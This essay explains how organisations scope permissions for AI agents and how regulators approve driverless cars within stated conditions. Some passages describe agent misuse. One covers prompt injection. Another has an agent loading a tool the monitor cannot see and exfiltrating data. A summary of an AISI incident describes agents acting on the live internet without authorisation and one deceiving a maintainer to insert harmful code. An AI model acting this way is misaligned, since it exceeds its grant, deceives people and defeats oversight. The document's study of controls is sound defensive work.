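# Choosing the unit of delegation when giving AI systems autonomy

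## Four units of delegation and the parts of a grant

An AI agent is a model together with the instructions, memory, tools and software through which it acts. Agents can send messages, change files, place orders and pay for them, so an organisation that uses one has to decide what it may do without asking first. That decision is a delegation, in which a person or organisation, the principal, gives the agent some authority and is accountable for how the agent uses it. The unit of delegation is what the permission attaches to, which can be the agent itself, one task, a class of actions, or an outcome that the agent has to reach.

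Purchasing is a useful example because companies have begun to delegate it to AI agents. Shao (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software, now lets customers authorise agents to buy some products without waiting for a person. Matt Yanchyshyn, the Amazon vice president in charge, told Shao that setting the guardrails is the buyer's responsibility, so the buyer has to write the permission.

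Take a company that wants an agent to buy supplies for its offices. It could write the permission in any of these ways:

- By agent: "The purchasing agent may buy on the company's account."
- By task: "The purchasing agent may buy the items on the attached list for the new branch office, and nothing more once that office opens."
- By action class: "The purchasing agent may order office supplies from approved vendors, up to a set price per order."
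- By outcome: "The purchasing agent must keep every office stocked this year at the lowest total cost, by whatever means it chooses."

Suppose the agent finds very cheap printer toner from a vendor nobody at the company has heard of. The agent-wide grant allows the order. The task grant allows it if toner is on the list, because the list doesn't restrict vendors. The action-class grant forbids it, though it would allow any number of small toner orders from approved vendors, whether or not the company needed them. The outcome grant gives the agent good reason to buy the toner, but equally good reason to scrap the printers and lease new ones, which the company may not have intended at all.

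### What a grant has to contain

None of those sentences is a complete permission. A grant is a recorded permission, and it needs a principal, a holder (the agent that receives it), the effects it permits, the conditions under which it applies, limits, an expiry, someone who may revoke it, and a rule about what to record. *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a protocol for verifying who authorised a transaction, gives an example similar to the supplies case. An employee named Jane delegates payments to an agent, and the record of her grant names her as principal and lists the approved vendors, the spending limits and the currency. It also bars the agent from passing its authority on and requires a biometric check above set thresholds.

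A company that writes "the model may buy" has not yet identified the holder of the grant, because one model can be part of many agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe an agent as a language model plus the software that turns its output into actions and connects it to tools. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a research survey, add that tasks sharing one model can have different identities and different grants. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, also want agents to have their own identities rather than impersonate their users. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether an employee or the employee's agent placed an order.

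For the permitted effects, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes task scoping (which actions or workflows the agent may carry out) from resource scoping (which information and tools it may use or change). Ibrahim and Li doubt that anyone can list every allowed operation in advance, since agents come up with actions that nobody foresaw. They prefer to restrict resources, and give the example of an agent that may edit proposals but not budgets. Restricting resources works less well for purchasing, where the resource is the company's money and the harm lies in what the agent spends it on.

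Permission for one effect also doesn't include permission for another. Shao notes that even if an agent has permission to purchase software, the company's IT staff may still have to review the vendor's data practices.

Conditions can change during the work. Ibrahim and Li, for example, imagine an employee whose agent may read her mailbox only inside the corporate network. Limits are easy to write badly. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent authorized to buy one item that delegates the job to two other agents and lets each buy one. Both stay within their limit, but the company can end up with two items. A retry after a timeout can have the same effect, because the first order may have gone through. So a limit has to specify whether it applies per order, per agent or across everything done under the grant.

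An AI system needs all this written down, although a new member of staff would manage with a fraction of it. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from an industry group called the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu argue that older rules assumed human delegates, who could interpret an ambiguity, ask about it or decline to act, whereas automated systems act as far as the rules permit. That is too strong a description of current agents, many of which do stop and ask, but a company would be unwise to count on it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* calls instructions in ordinary language an incomplete permission tool, partly because users give wrong instructions and partly because of prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads (a vendor's web page, say) contains commands that the agent then follows.

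The units differ in which parts of the grant they settle by themselves.

| Unit | What it fixes | What it leaves to the agent, unless the company adds more |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The holder | What to buy, from whom, how often and for what purpose |
| Task | The purpose and the end | The steps, the vendors and any detail missing from the list |
| Action class | The permitted effects, and often a limit on each action | When to act, how many times and why |
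| Outcome | The result and how to measure it | The means, and with them most of the effects |

Unlike the other three units, an outcome is not one of the parts of a grant. It gives the agent a goal but doesn't specify what the agent may do to reach it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report. It could process approved records locally, or it could retrieve a broader dataset and send that to an outside analysis service. Both plans might produce an equally good report, but they need quite different permissions. "Keep the offices stocked" becomes a usable grant only when the company adds a ceiling on what the agent may ever do, whatever it achieves.

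### Unit and level of autonomy

Much of the writing on AI autonomy concerns how much a person takes part while the agent works, which is a separate choice from the unit of delegation. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator runs the work and calls on the agent for help, a consultant gives feedback on the agent's plans, and an observer mostly watches. To show that the level is a design decision, they keep the model, tools, environment and request the same and vary only the user's role. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they use to mean what the agent's tools let it do. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy.

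The company can combine any of these levels with any unit. It could give the agent the task of equipping the branch office, then confirm every order or none of them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also treats the granularity of a request, the freedom to pursue its parts and the monitoring of the work as separate dimensions.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at ExxonMobil, ranks five levels of allowed autonomy. At the third, an agent carries out workflows under supervision. At the fourth, people set goals and constraints and no longer approve single actions. This ranking ties outcome grants to light supervision, but an outcome grant can also come with close supervision. A company can set an agent a goal and still have a clerk confirm each order, although this will be slow.

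Approving one purchase also need not change the standing grant. In the example from *Provable Authority*, the agent prepares a payment beyond its own limits to a new vendor, and Jane can approve it under her personal authority. The agent's next proposal is subject to the same limits as before. Zhou and Zhang use "approval" more broadly, for a confirmation that either permits one sensitive operation or expands the grant. The record should show which of the two happened, because otherwise a series of one-time approvals will start to look like an expanded grant.

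Adding an approver does not make an action reversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether a person must approve an action depends on the design of the oversight, while whether anyone can undo it depends on the action. For example, if the branch office's desks are made to measure and the vendor takes no returns, the desks can't be returned even if a person approved the order.

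### Competence, access and authority

It is also easy to confuse what the agent can do well, what its software connections let it do, and what it has permission to do. Zheng and colleagues compare the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but must still seek approval. In their framework, an assessment of capability sets the maximum autonomy an organisation may allow. The organisation then chooses a level at or below that maximum after weighing the risk, including whether it could reverse the agent's actions. A good record at choosing suppliers is therefore a reason to consider a wider grant, but does not itself widen the existing one.

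Access causes more trouble in practice, because a computer system enforces only the restrictions it receives. Zhou and Zhang describe a case in which a user permits an agent to send one summary to one recipient, Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but the credential, the digital token that the mail service accepts as proof of permission, carries only a general right to send mail. The mail service can therefore check the token correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. The same problem arises in the supplies case if the company approves a list of vendors and then gives the agent an ordinary payment card.

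Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, draw a related distinction between authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which determines whether the request is allowed. A vendor's website may be able to verify that it is dealing with the company's agent but not whether the agent may buy a sofa. One remedy is to limit an agent's access to what it is authorised to do. In *Provable Authority*, the payment agent receives a single-use authorisation for each routine invoice, tied to that transaction, and never gets unrestricted use of the bank account.

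### Two tests for a unit

A company choosing between units can apply the same two tests to each. One is whether the company can revoke a grant, which means ending it before it would end on its own. The company needs to be able to name the authority it wants to withdraw, stop it in time, and leave other work running.

When a grant covers a whole agent, the company can easily name what to withdraw and switch the agent off, but that agent may also be handling returns for another department. In *VERA* (2026), a proposal for withdrawing authority in networks of agents, the principal names the particular handoff to cancel. An agent then loses its authority only if no other valid chain of grants connects it to a principal. Withdrawing more than that stops legitimate work, and withdrawing less leaves some agents acting on authority that no longer exists. This rule suits companies where any one valid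 grant is enough to authorize an agent, but *VERA* acknowledges that other policies need other rules.

Stopping a job in time is harder. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) shows how cancellation can fail despite the usual signs of success. A controller cancels a job, revokes the token that began it and sees the local program exit. But the job had already placed a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. A remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a real effect. If this worker also serves a second, valid grant, deleting the worker would stop that work too, but leaving it untouched could let it finish the cancelled job using the second grant's permission.

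Such an in-flight effect, which is set in motion before revocation but may still occur after it, is common in purchasing because the vendor may already have the order. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking the agent's credential does not cancel a request that another service has received. Nor can it recall information that has reached its recipient. Bucci and Lu add that a revocation can arrive just as the agent acts, so the rules should state in advance whether an action under way may finish.

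The other test is whether an agent's actions can be audited, meaning checked later against the grant under which it took them. This requires a standard written beforehand and a record that shows whether the agent met it. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) observes that a procurement agent could complete its task while violating approval policy or overstepping its access rights. Full supply rooms in December are good evidence that the agent reached its outcome, but they don't show whether it gave a vendor the staff's home addresses to get a discount. If the company never wrote a rule about sharing addresses, the auditor has no standard to check that act against.

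A list of orders shows that the agent bought paper, but Bucci and Lu want the record to include the basis of each action as well: which authority the agent relied on, under what conditions, and at what point in the chain someone or something decided to act. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources, looking for agent actions that an investigator could trace to a person, that stayed within what the person had delegated, and that the person could contest afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably achieved all three from end to end.

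### Which unit carries the main limit

They propose deciding permission action by action, when the agent calls a tool. There is a strong case for checking then, since a grant may have lapsed or changed after the work began. But the check needs a rule, which can come from any of the four units. It can test whether this is the right agent, whether the order belongs to the branch-office task, whether the vendor is on the approved list, or whether there is money left under the ceiling. Checking every call doesn't require asking a person every time because, as Zhou and Zhang note, several calls may carry out one decision that the user has already approved.

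Real grants mix the units. On AWS Marketplace, a company can give agents a budget for certain products and set rules for which purchases are referred to a person. In an example from Shao, an agent is building a website and needs a sign-in service for the login page. The grant has a holder, a task, a class of purchases and a level of human involvement. To find which unit sets the main limit, one can imagine a purchase the company would regret and ask which line of the grant would have blocked it. If the agent tries to buy a second sign-in service after the website is finished, the product category and the budget may both allow it, and only a grant that ends with the task would block the purchase.

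## Granting authority to a whole agent

A grant that reads "The purchasing agent may buy on the company's account" would let the agent buy the second sign-in service, or anything else for sale. The grant specifies little beyond who holds the authority, so the company has to define "the purchasing agent" exactly and notice when the agent is no longer the one it approved.

### Writing the grant

The company starts by naming the agent and someone accountable for it. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for managing agents' identities, a sponsor (a person or a group) is accountable for the agent's purpose, and an owner manages its technical settings. Either can disable the agent, according to Microsoft, but only an owner can turn it back on. Microsoft advises sponsors to confirm every 6 to 12 months that each agent is still needed, and advises companies to search every quarter for agents with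 no sponsor. A purchasing agent whose sponsor has left the company can keep spending for a long time before anyone thinks to stop it.

Next, the company gives the agent an identity and credentials that nobody else uses. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends issuing each agent its own cryptographic keys and entering it in a registry. Systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry. The credentials should also be short-lived. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency, warns that anyone who obtains an ordinary access token can use it, and that people often leave them in configuration files and logs.

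The company also records the agent's version, including its model, instructions and tools. The six agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions, and want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected code. What remains is to set a ceiling and decide which changes end the grant. The finished text might read:

> Version 3 of the office purchasing agent may use its catalogue, ordering and email tools to buy on the company's account. It may spend at most $20,000 a quarter and may not sign contracts or pass its authority to another agent. It must log every order under its own name. The head of facilities owns the agent, and she or the IT duty manager may switch it off. The grant ends on 31 December, or earlier if anyone changes the agent's model, adds a tool or connects the agent to another account.

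*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asked the public whether an agent's identity record should be fixed or vary with the task, and how permissions should change when an agent gains tools. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

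### Borrowed and shared accounts

A company can save time by letting the agent log in as an employee, or through a service account (an account for software) that several programs share. Either shortcut fails both tests from the previous section. Suppose the agent places orders through the account of a buyer named Maria. If the company disables the account to stop the agent, it also locks Maria out, and an auditor can't tell her orders from the agent's. A shared service account has the same problems, because disabling it stops every program that uses it and an auditor can't tell from the log which one acted.

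NIST finds this pattern common among agents that run on an employee's own computer, where they can impersonate the employee and use all of her access. Agents can also share an identity by default. According to Microsoft, agents in a project on Foundry, its service for building agents, share one identity until the developer publishes them. An unpublished agent that places real orders would therefore place them under the project's shared identity.

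In December 2025 an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud services, and the *Financial Times* linked it to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. According to a summary by The Decoder, a news site, the newspaper found that the AI tools had an operator's permissions and no peer review. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Its spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Even if Amazon is right that AI was not at fault, its explanation is a good argument against letting an agent borrow an employee's permissions, because the agent also acquires any mistakes in how the company set up that employee's role.

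Giving an agent its own identity doesn't make its log sufficient for detecting misuse. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, whose permissions the organisation checked only at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The log correctly records which agent acted, but its entries look normal because they carry a trusted agent's identity, and the organisation had set no limit that would have made the payments stand out.

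### Levels of autonomy and certificates

Anyone granting authority to a whole agent also has to decide how much a person takes part in its work. Feng and colleagues illustrate their five levels of autonomy with an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents on a computer it shares with the user. The user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

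| Level and user's role | How the work proceeds | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request | The whole workflow |
| 2. Collaborator | The two divide a shared plan, so that the agent might read reports while the user analyses data | The user can edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
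| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user which literature to explore | The user can comment, request changes and pause the agent, but may be unable to take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | The user can approve or refuse, and can choose beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5. Observer | The agent produces the full report alone | The user can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

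The levels differ in how finely the user can withdraw authority. A collaborator can take back one piece of work, whereas an observer can only stop everything. Level 4 seems to suit purchasing, but Feng and colleagues warn that users may approve requests without much thought, and that the agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. The six agencies would have the system's designers or operators decide which actions are consequential. In purchasing, an operator could require approval for every order above a set price.

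Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, digital documents stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification (such as its model, prompts and tools) and its operating environment. They suggest that a third party issue the certificate to the developer. This could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation organisation METR, or a company.

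The developer would give the certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with proof that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring autonomy with an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it misses the required score, a standby user helps a little more in each round until the agent passes, and the amount of help it needed determines its level.

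This method measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, but a company that buys a level 4 agent wants to know whether the agent will ask before taking a consequential action. An agent could need a person's help to finish hard tasks and still place an expensive order without asking. The certifier would have to test separately whether the agent asks first.

A change to the agent's specification or environment could invalidate the certificate. The developer would then have to apply again, although the certifier could review minor updates faster. Feng and colleagues give the examples of adding a tool that can alter a database and moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. Regulators also tie approval of driving systems to stated conditions. A certificate would still not be a grant of authority, because it limits how independently an agent works but does not specify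 what the agent may buy.

### When the agent changes under a live grant

Certificates depend on someone noticing a change and reapplying, but an agent can change in the middle of a job. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) examines when an existing grant remains valid after such a change. In its main example, a user authorises a coding agent to find out why a software test fails. The agent later saves untrusted tool output as a rule for future use. It might also replace a local test routine with one that uses the network, or hand the next phase to a subagent that releases software. If the grant continues, the changed agent may have access to the code, the network and the release system, although the user evaluated only the earlier version.

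They sort the changes that can make a grant stale into six overlapping classes:

- control state, such as a new model, instruction or stored memory
- capability, such as a new tool or credential
- delegation, such as a new subagent
- task phase, such as moving from testing code to publishing it
- trust context, as when text from a web page becomes a lasting instruction
- enforcement, such as a weaker approval rule or a log that the agent can edit

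A change in task phase is the easiest to overlook. When the coding agent goes from testing a fix to uploading it to a shared server, its model, memory and tools can stay the same, but its actions now affect other people. A company that checks only the list of tools would see no change. The same applies when a purchasing agent moves from comparing prices to placing orders.

Under Zhang and Zhang's remedy, the user fixes three things when issuing the grant. The first is the transition envelope, a list of the kinds of change after which the grant can remain in force. If any other change occurs, a monitor (software that the agent can't alter) suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action would be harmless. The second is a ceiling, B, which is the set of all effects that the agent may ever cause under the grant. The third is an initial authority that lies within B.

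After that, the agent's active authority can vary. At each time t the system proposes a set of permitted effects, and the monitor applies one rule:

P(t) = proposed authority at time t ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means that P(t), the authority in force, contains only the effects in both sets. Suppose B contains reading code, editing it and running local tests, and the coding agent starts with permission to read and test. If the system later proposes reading, editing, testing and releasing the software to customers, the rule removes the release because it isn't in B. Editing is in B, but it would expand the agent's current authority, so the agent gets it only if the evidence the grant requires is available. The system can reduce the agent's authority without any evidence.

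The evidence could be passed tests or a low error rate, but an agent can often produce these itself. A purchasing agent, for example, could qualify for larger orders by placing a hundred flawless small ones. Zhang and Zhang accept this kind of evidence for deciding how much of B to activate, because at worst the agent obtains all of B, which the user has already accepted. They object to schemes in which good performance eventually removes the limit. Part of B stays out of the agent's reach only if the grant requires something the agent can't produce itself, such as a fresh signature from the finance director. They also recommend dropping permissions the agent hasn't used for a while, because otherwise its authority tends to grow to all of B and stay there.

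### What the ceiling guarantees

Zhang and Zhang prove a "non-amplification" theorem, by which no change to an agent can extend its protected effects beyond the ceilings that the user has issued. The short version has four assumptions:

- Every protected effect has to pass through the monitor.
- An action never does more than the monitor verified when it checked the request.
- All active authority, including any that the agent delegates, lies within a ceiling that the user issued.
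- The agent can't control the monitor.

The proof is a chain of inclusions. An action's actual effects lie within its requested effects, which lie within P(t), which lies within B. A fuller version derives the third assumption from attenuation, the rule that delegated authority can only be narrower than what the agent received. It also requires each action to rely on a single grant, so that an agent can't combine two narrow grants to justify an action that neither allows.

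The second assumption is the hardest to meet. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which the agent's software loads a network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then requests permission to run a local test. The monitor correctly allows it based on the information it has, but the test sends its output to an outside server. The agent can repeat this without limit. Companies that rent a model have a related problem with the transition envelope, because the provider may change the model without telling them.

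Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't show that an action serves the user's purpose or that the user would accept the changed agent. It also doesn't rule out harmful combinations of permitted acts. A purchasing agent might be allowed to read one supplier's confidential quote and to email another supplier, and B would not stop it from putting the quote in the email. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing B and have not measured how often agents outgrow their grants or how often harmless changes would cause a suspension.

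### Access wider than the intended authority

A ceiling is also of little use if it is far too high. Tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, showed this in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

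None of the agents broke out of the test environment. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had not told the agents to avoid other uses of the internet. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, in which an agent's access is broader than the authority people meant to give it. If B had contained everything the open internet allows, all 19 actions would have fallen within it, and Zhang and Zhang's theorem would have held throughout.

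A transition envelope might have helped more. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier generations of models, and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. If the grant had ended with each change of model, AISI would have had to reconsider it each time. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time, and is adding monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope as they happen.

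The case is weak evidence about how often ordinary agents exceed their authority. The conditions were unusual, and some instructions wrongly led the agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI also can't yet tell when the agents understood that their actions were real. But some agents exceeded their authority even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so the faulty instructions don't fully explain the behavior.

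### When one grant is enough

An agent-wide grant is attractive because it needs little administration. The company writes one record, names one owner, and doesn't have to amend the grant whenever the agent gets a new job. This is useful when the work is varied, because, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge, an agent's necessary actions may not be fully predictable when a company deploys it. The grant also spares people frequent permission requests. NIST warns that users who get such requests learn to click "allow" by reflex, and their approval then no longer shows that anyone made a decision.

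A single off switch is also valuable in an emergency, when nobody has time to work out which permission an agent is misusing. Microsoft says a company using its system can build many agents from one template and block them all by disabling the template. At AISI, staff ended every run within an hour of the first alert, but they then had to work with GitHub, which hosts the software project, to remove what an agent had left there.

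An auditor can check less when a company grants authority to a whole agent. She can confirm who acted, whether the agent was the approved version and whether it stayed under its ceiling, but not whether the company needed what the agent bought.

The six agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company can follow that advice and still use an agent-wide grant if the agent has few tools and a low spending limit. For example, it could give the purchasing agent a $500 prepaid card and no access to other company accounts or confidential files. The owner could then let the agent choose which stationery to buy, since it could waste at most $500.

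## How driverless cars are approved for stated conditions

A card with a $500 limit works because it caps the damage an agent can do. A driverless car can kill someone on any trip, so regulators restrict the conditions under which it may drive itself. They approve a system, much as an agent-wide grant approves an agent, and set most of the limits through a detailed list of conditions.

### The operational design domain

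Engineers call that list the operational design domain. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering body SAE International, describes it as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". These can include place, weather, time of day and whether certain kinds of road or traffic are present. One of its examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at 25 mph or less. Another is a truck that collects parts from a port by day and takes them along a set route to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

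A city robotaxi might have a domain like this:

| Condition | Limit | How the car could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Public streets inside a mapped part of the city centre | Satellite position and stored map |
| Road type | Paved streets with a speed limit of 35 mph or less, and no level crossings | Stored map and cameras |
| Speed | 35 mph or less | Wheel sensors |
| Time | 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. | Clock |
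| Weather | Dry or light rain, with visibility of at least 150 metres | Cameras, radar and a weather service |
| Road state | Readable lane markings and no unmapped roadworks | Cameras and stored map |
| Communications | A working link to the support centre | Regular test signals |

SAE International treats the stated conditions as a single domain, however many variables it contains, and a system works as designed only when every variable is within its limit. If the domain excludes snow, an empty, familiar street at noon is outside it when snow is falling.

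A vehicle can drive itself with modest technology if its operating conditions are restricted enough. Airport shuttles have run without drivers for decades because they follow a fixed course behind barriers that keep everyone else out. A car that mixes with other traffic in bad weather needs far more capable technology, even if a person is ready to take over.

### What happens at the boundary

Suppose fog closes in on the robotaxi at nine in the evening. It then has to go through several steps:

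1. **Detect the change.** The car has to notice that visibility has fallen below 150 metres. A brief lapse need not count as leaving the domain. In an example from SAE International, a motorway system that needs visible lane lines gets across a short faded stretch by using its map and following the car ahead. When the lines disappear for longer, it asks the person in the driver's seat to take over.
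2. **Hand over, if a person has that role.** A Level 3 system relies on someone who is ready to drive. It issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person takes over.
3. **Fall back, if nobody does.** A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi's, has to manage alone. It might turn on its hazard lights, pull onto the hard shoulder and call for help. It may drive outside its domain for a short time while doing this.
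4. **Reach a minimal risk condition.** This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue.

Under guidance from the University of York, a maker has to demonstrate that the car operates safely within its stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control to a person. A car that meets the first requirement can still be unsafe if, for example, it is approved only for clear weather and fails to detect fog.

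The last step is somewhat unclear, because SAE International accepts that a minimal risk condition may mean stopping in the car's current path, which could be a busy lane. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objects that if the condition is whatever state a system can manage, every system reaches it and the difference between Levels 3 and 4 disappears. Its commentary distinguishes what a system can achieve from what people should expect of it, given the road and the rest of the vehicle. If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, no system could do better than stop in its lane. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may again be the best the system can do, but the rest of the vehicle could still have reached the shoulder, so the driving system has failed.

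The same distinction is useful for a purchasing agent. An agent that halts after paying a deposit but before arranging delivery has stopped, but it has left the order unfinished. The company should decide beforehand what the agent must do before stopping, such as completing or cancelling any order it has begun.

### What California approves

SAE International's document imposes no requirements, and makers assign levels to their own systems, but California gave the domain legal force. *Order to Adopt* contains the deployment rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised in April 2026. Those rules require a maker to identify the domain and certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. The maker also has to list the weather, traffic and road features that the cars can't handle, and explain how a car recognises bad weather and what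 it does if it ends up outside the domain.

The permit covers the system within that domain, and the DMV doesn't approve individual trips or manoeuvres. A robotaxi's passenger can choose any address in the area, and the car decides when to change lanes. In the terms used for grants, the maker is the holder, the domain sets the conditions, and the permit allows in advance any driving within them that obeys traffic law.

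California approves driverless vehicles in stages. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker must test with a safety driver and then without one before applying for commercial deployment. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, which weigh 10,001 pounds or more when loaded. The test miles must cover the whole intended domain, so a maker can't collect them all on quiet roads in good weather. Up to 400,000 of a heavy vehicle's miles in each phase may come from outside California if the maker supplies the same reports. A maker must reach these totals to apply, but reaching them doesn't by itself prove that a system is safe.

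The maker also prepares a safety case, which California DMV's *Express Terms* defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. It must cover equipment failures, hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, risks specific to AI, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations. The DMV receives a description of the evidence but may not receive all of it. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence can be very long and technical, and that no single safety standard exists for automated driving. Makers therefore state which standards they used. The DMV can ask for more information and consult outside experts, but its approval still depends heavily on the maker's account.

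In California, a maker has to apply again before it adds an area, a type of road or a vehicle model, changes the hours, drops a restriction, or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph. The new application needs an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles, or 250,000 for heavy vehicles. New software isn't on the list, although the DMV can suspend a permit at once if a maker deploys undisclosed functions. The state therefore controls changes in the conditions more closely than changes in the approved driving software.

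A deployment permit has no expiry date, so California relies on reports to decide when to intervene. Makers report every quarter on miles driven and on driverless cars that got stuck. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a car break a traffic law while driving itself can issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance. The maker must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can also request details of any drive outside the domain, including the car's coordinates, its software version and the measures the maker took.

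Robotaxi companies have a second regulator, California's Public Utilities Commission. The new rules leave its separate requirements unchanged, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

### The UN rules

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes two instruments: UN Regulation No. 185, which contains common provisions for approving vehicles, and a parallel global technical regulation, which takes effect through each country's own rulemaking.

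Like California, the UN asks for a safety case. UN News (2026) reports that makers also need an audited safety management system, which is an organised way of finding and controlling risks throughout the driving system's life. Any simulator they use for testing must meet strict credibility criteria. ERTICO, a European transport partnership, adds in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) that makers must keep monitoring their systems in service.

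Sidley describes this as a safety-assurance approach that doesn't rely on stated performance figures. The approach suits a machine that will meet situations nobody tested, but it gives regulators less to measure. Judging whether a maker's argument that its car is safe in fog is sound is harder than checking whether the car stopped within 40 metres. In-service monitoring matters partly because some of these arguments will turn out to be wrong.

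### Narrowing a domain or suspending a permit

California had to choose between partial and complete withdrawal in 2023, when General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 17 August, one collided with a fire engine, injuring the taxi's passenger (Hull, 2023). The DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. Hull called this an order, but the DMV said in a statement that it had "requested" the reduction, as quoted in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*.

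The agreement reduced the fleet but did not change the domain, so the remaining cars could use the same streets in the same weather. Having fewer cars on the road made another such collision less likely overall, but each car was as likely as before to have one.

The second accident happened on 2 October. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), another vehicle struck a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. The DMV says the video Cruise showed officials the next day ended at the first stop, and that Cruise didn't mention the later movement. The DMV learned of that movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

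On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, effective immediately. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives no end date and cites both the performance of the cars and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

Limiting the cars to a smaller domain would have done little about this hazard, because a person can end up under a car on almost any street and in any weather. The danger came from pulling over, which is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition. The DMV reasoned that a fault in a car under the deployment permit cast doubt on the cars under the driverless testing permit too. Leaving supervised testing in place also made sense, because a safety driver could have kept the car still.

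The missing footage mattered as much as the manoeuvre because a regulator has to know which conditions cause trouble before it can narrow a domain, and it learns much of this from the maker. If it can't trust what the maker tells it, it can't be confident that any smaller domain is safe.

California's 2026 rules set out the choices more formally:

| Measure | Who uses it | What it withdraws | How quickly |
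|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency geofence | An emergency response official | Use of one area for a stated period | The maker must direct its fleet within two minutes |
| Operational restriction | The DMV | Some of the cars, places, road types, weather or hours, or permission to drive with nobody from the maker aboard | After 30 days' notice, or at once for an imminent hazard |
| Suspension | The DMV | Deployment of the affected cars until the maker deals with the problem | After 30 days' notice, or at once on listed grounds |

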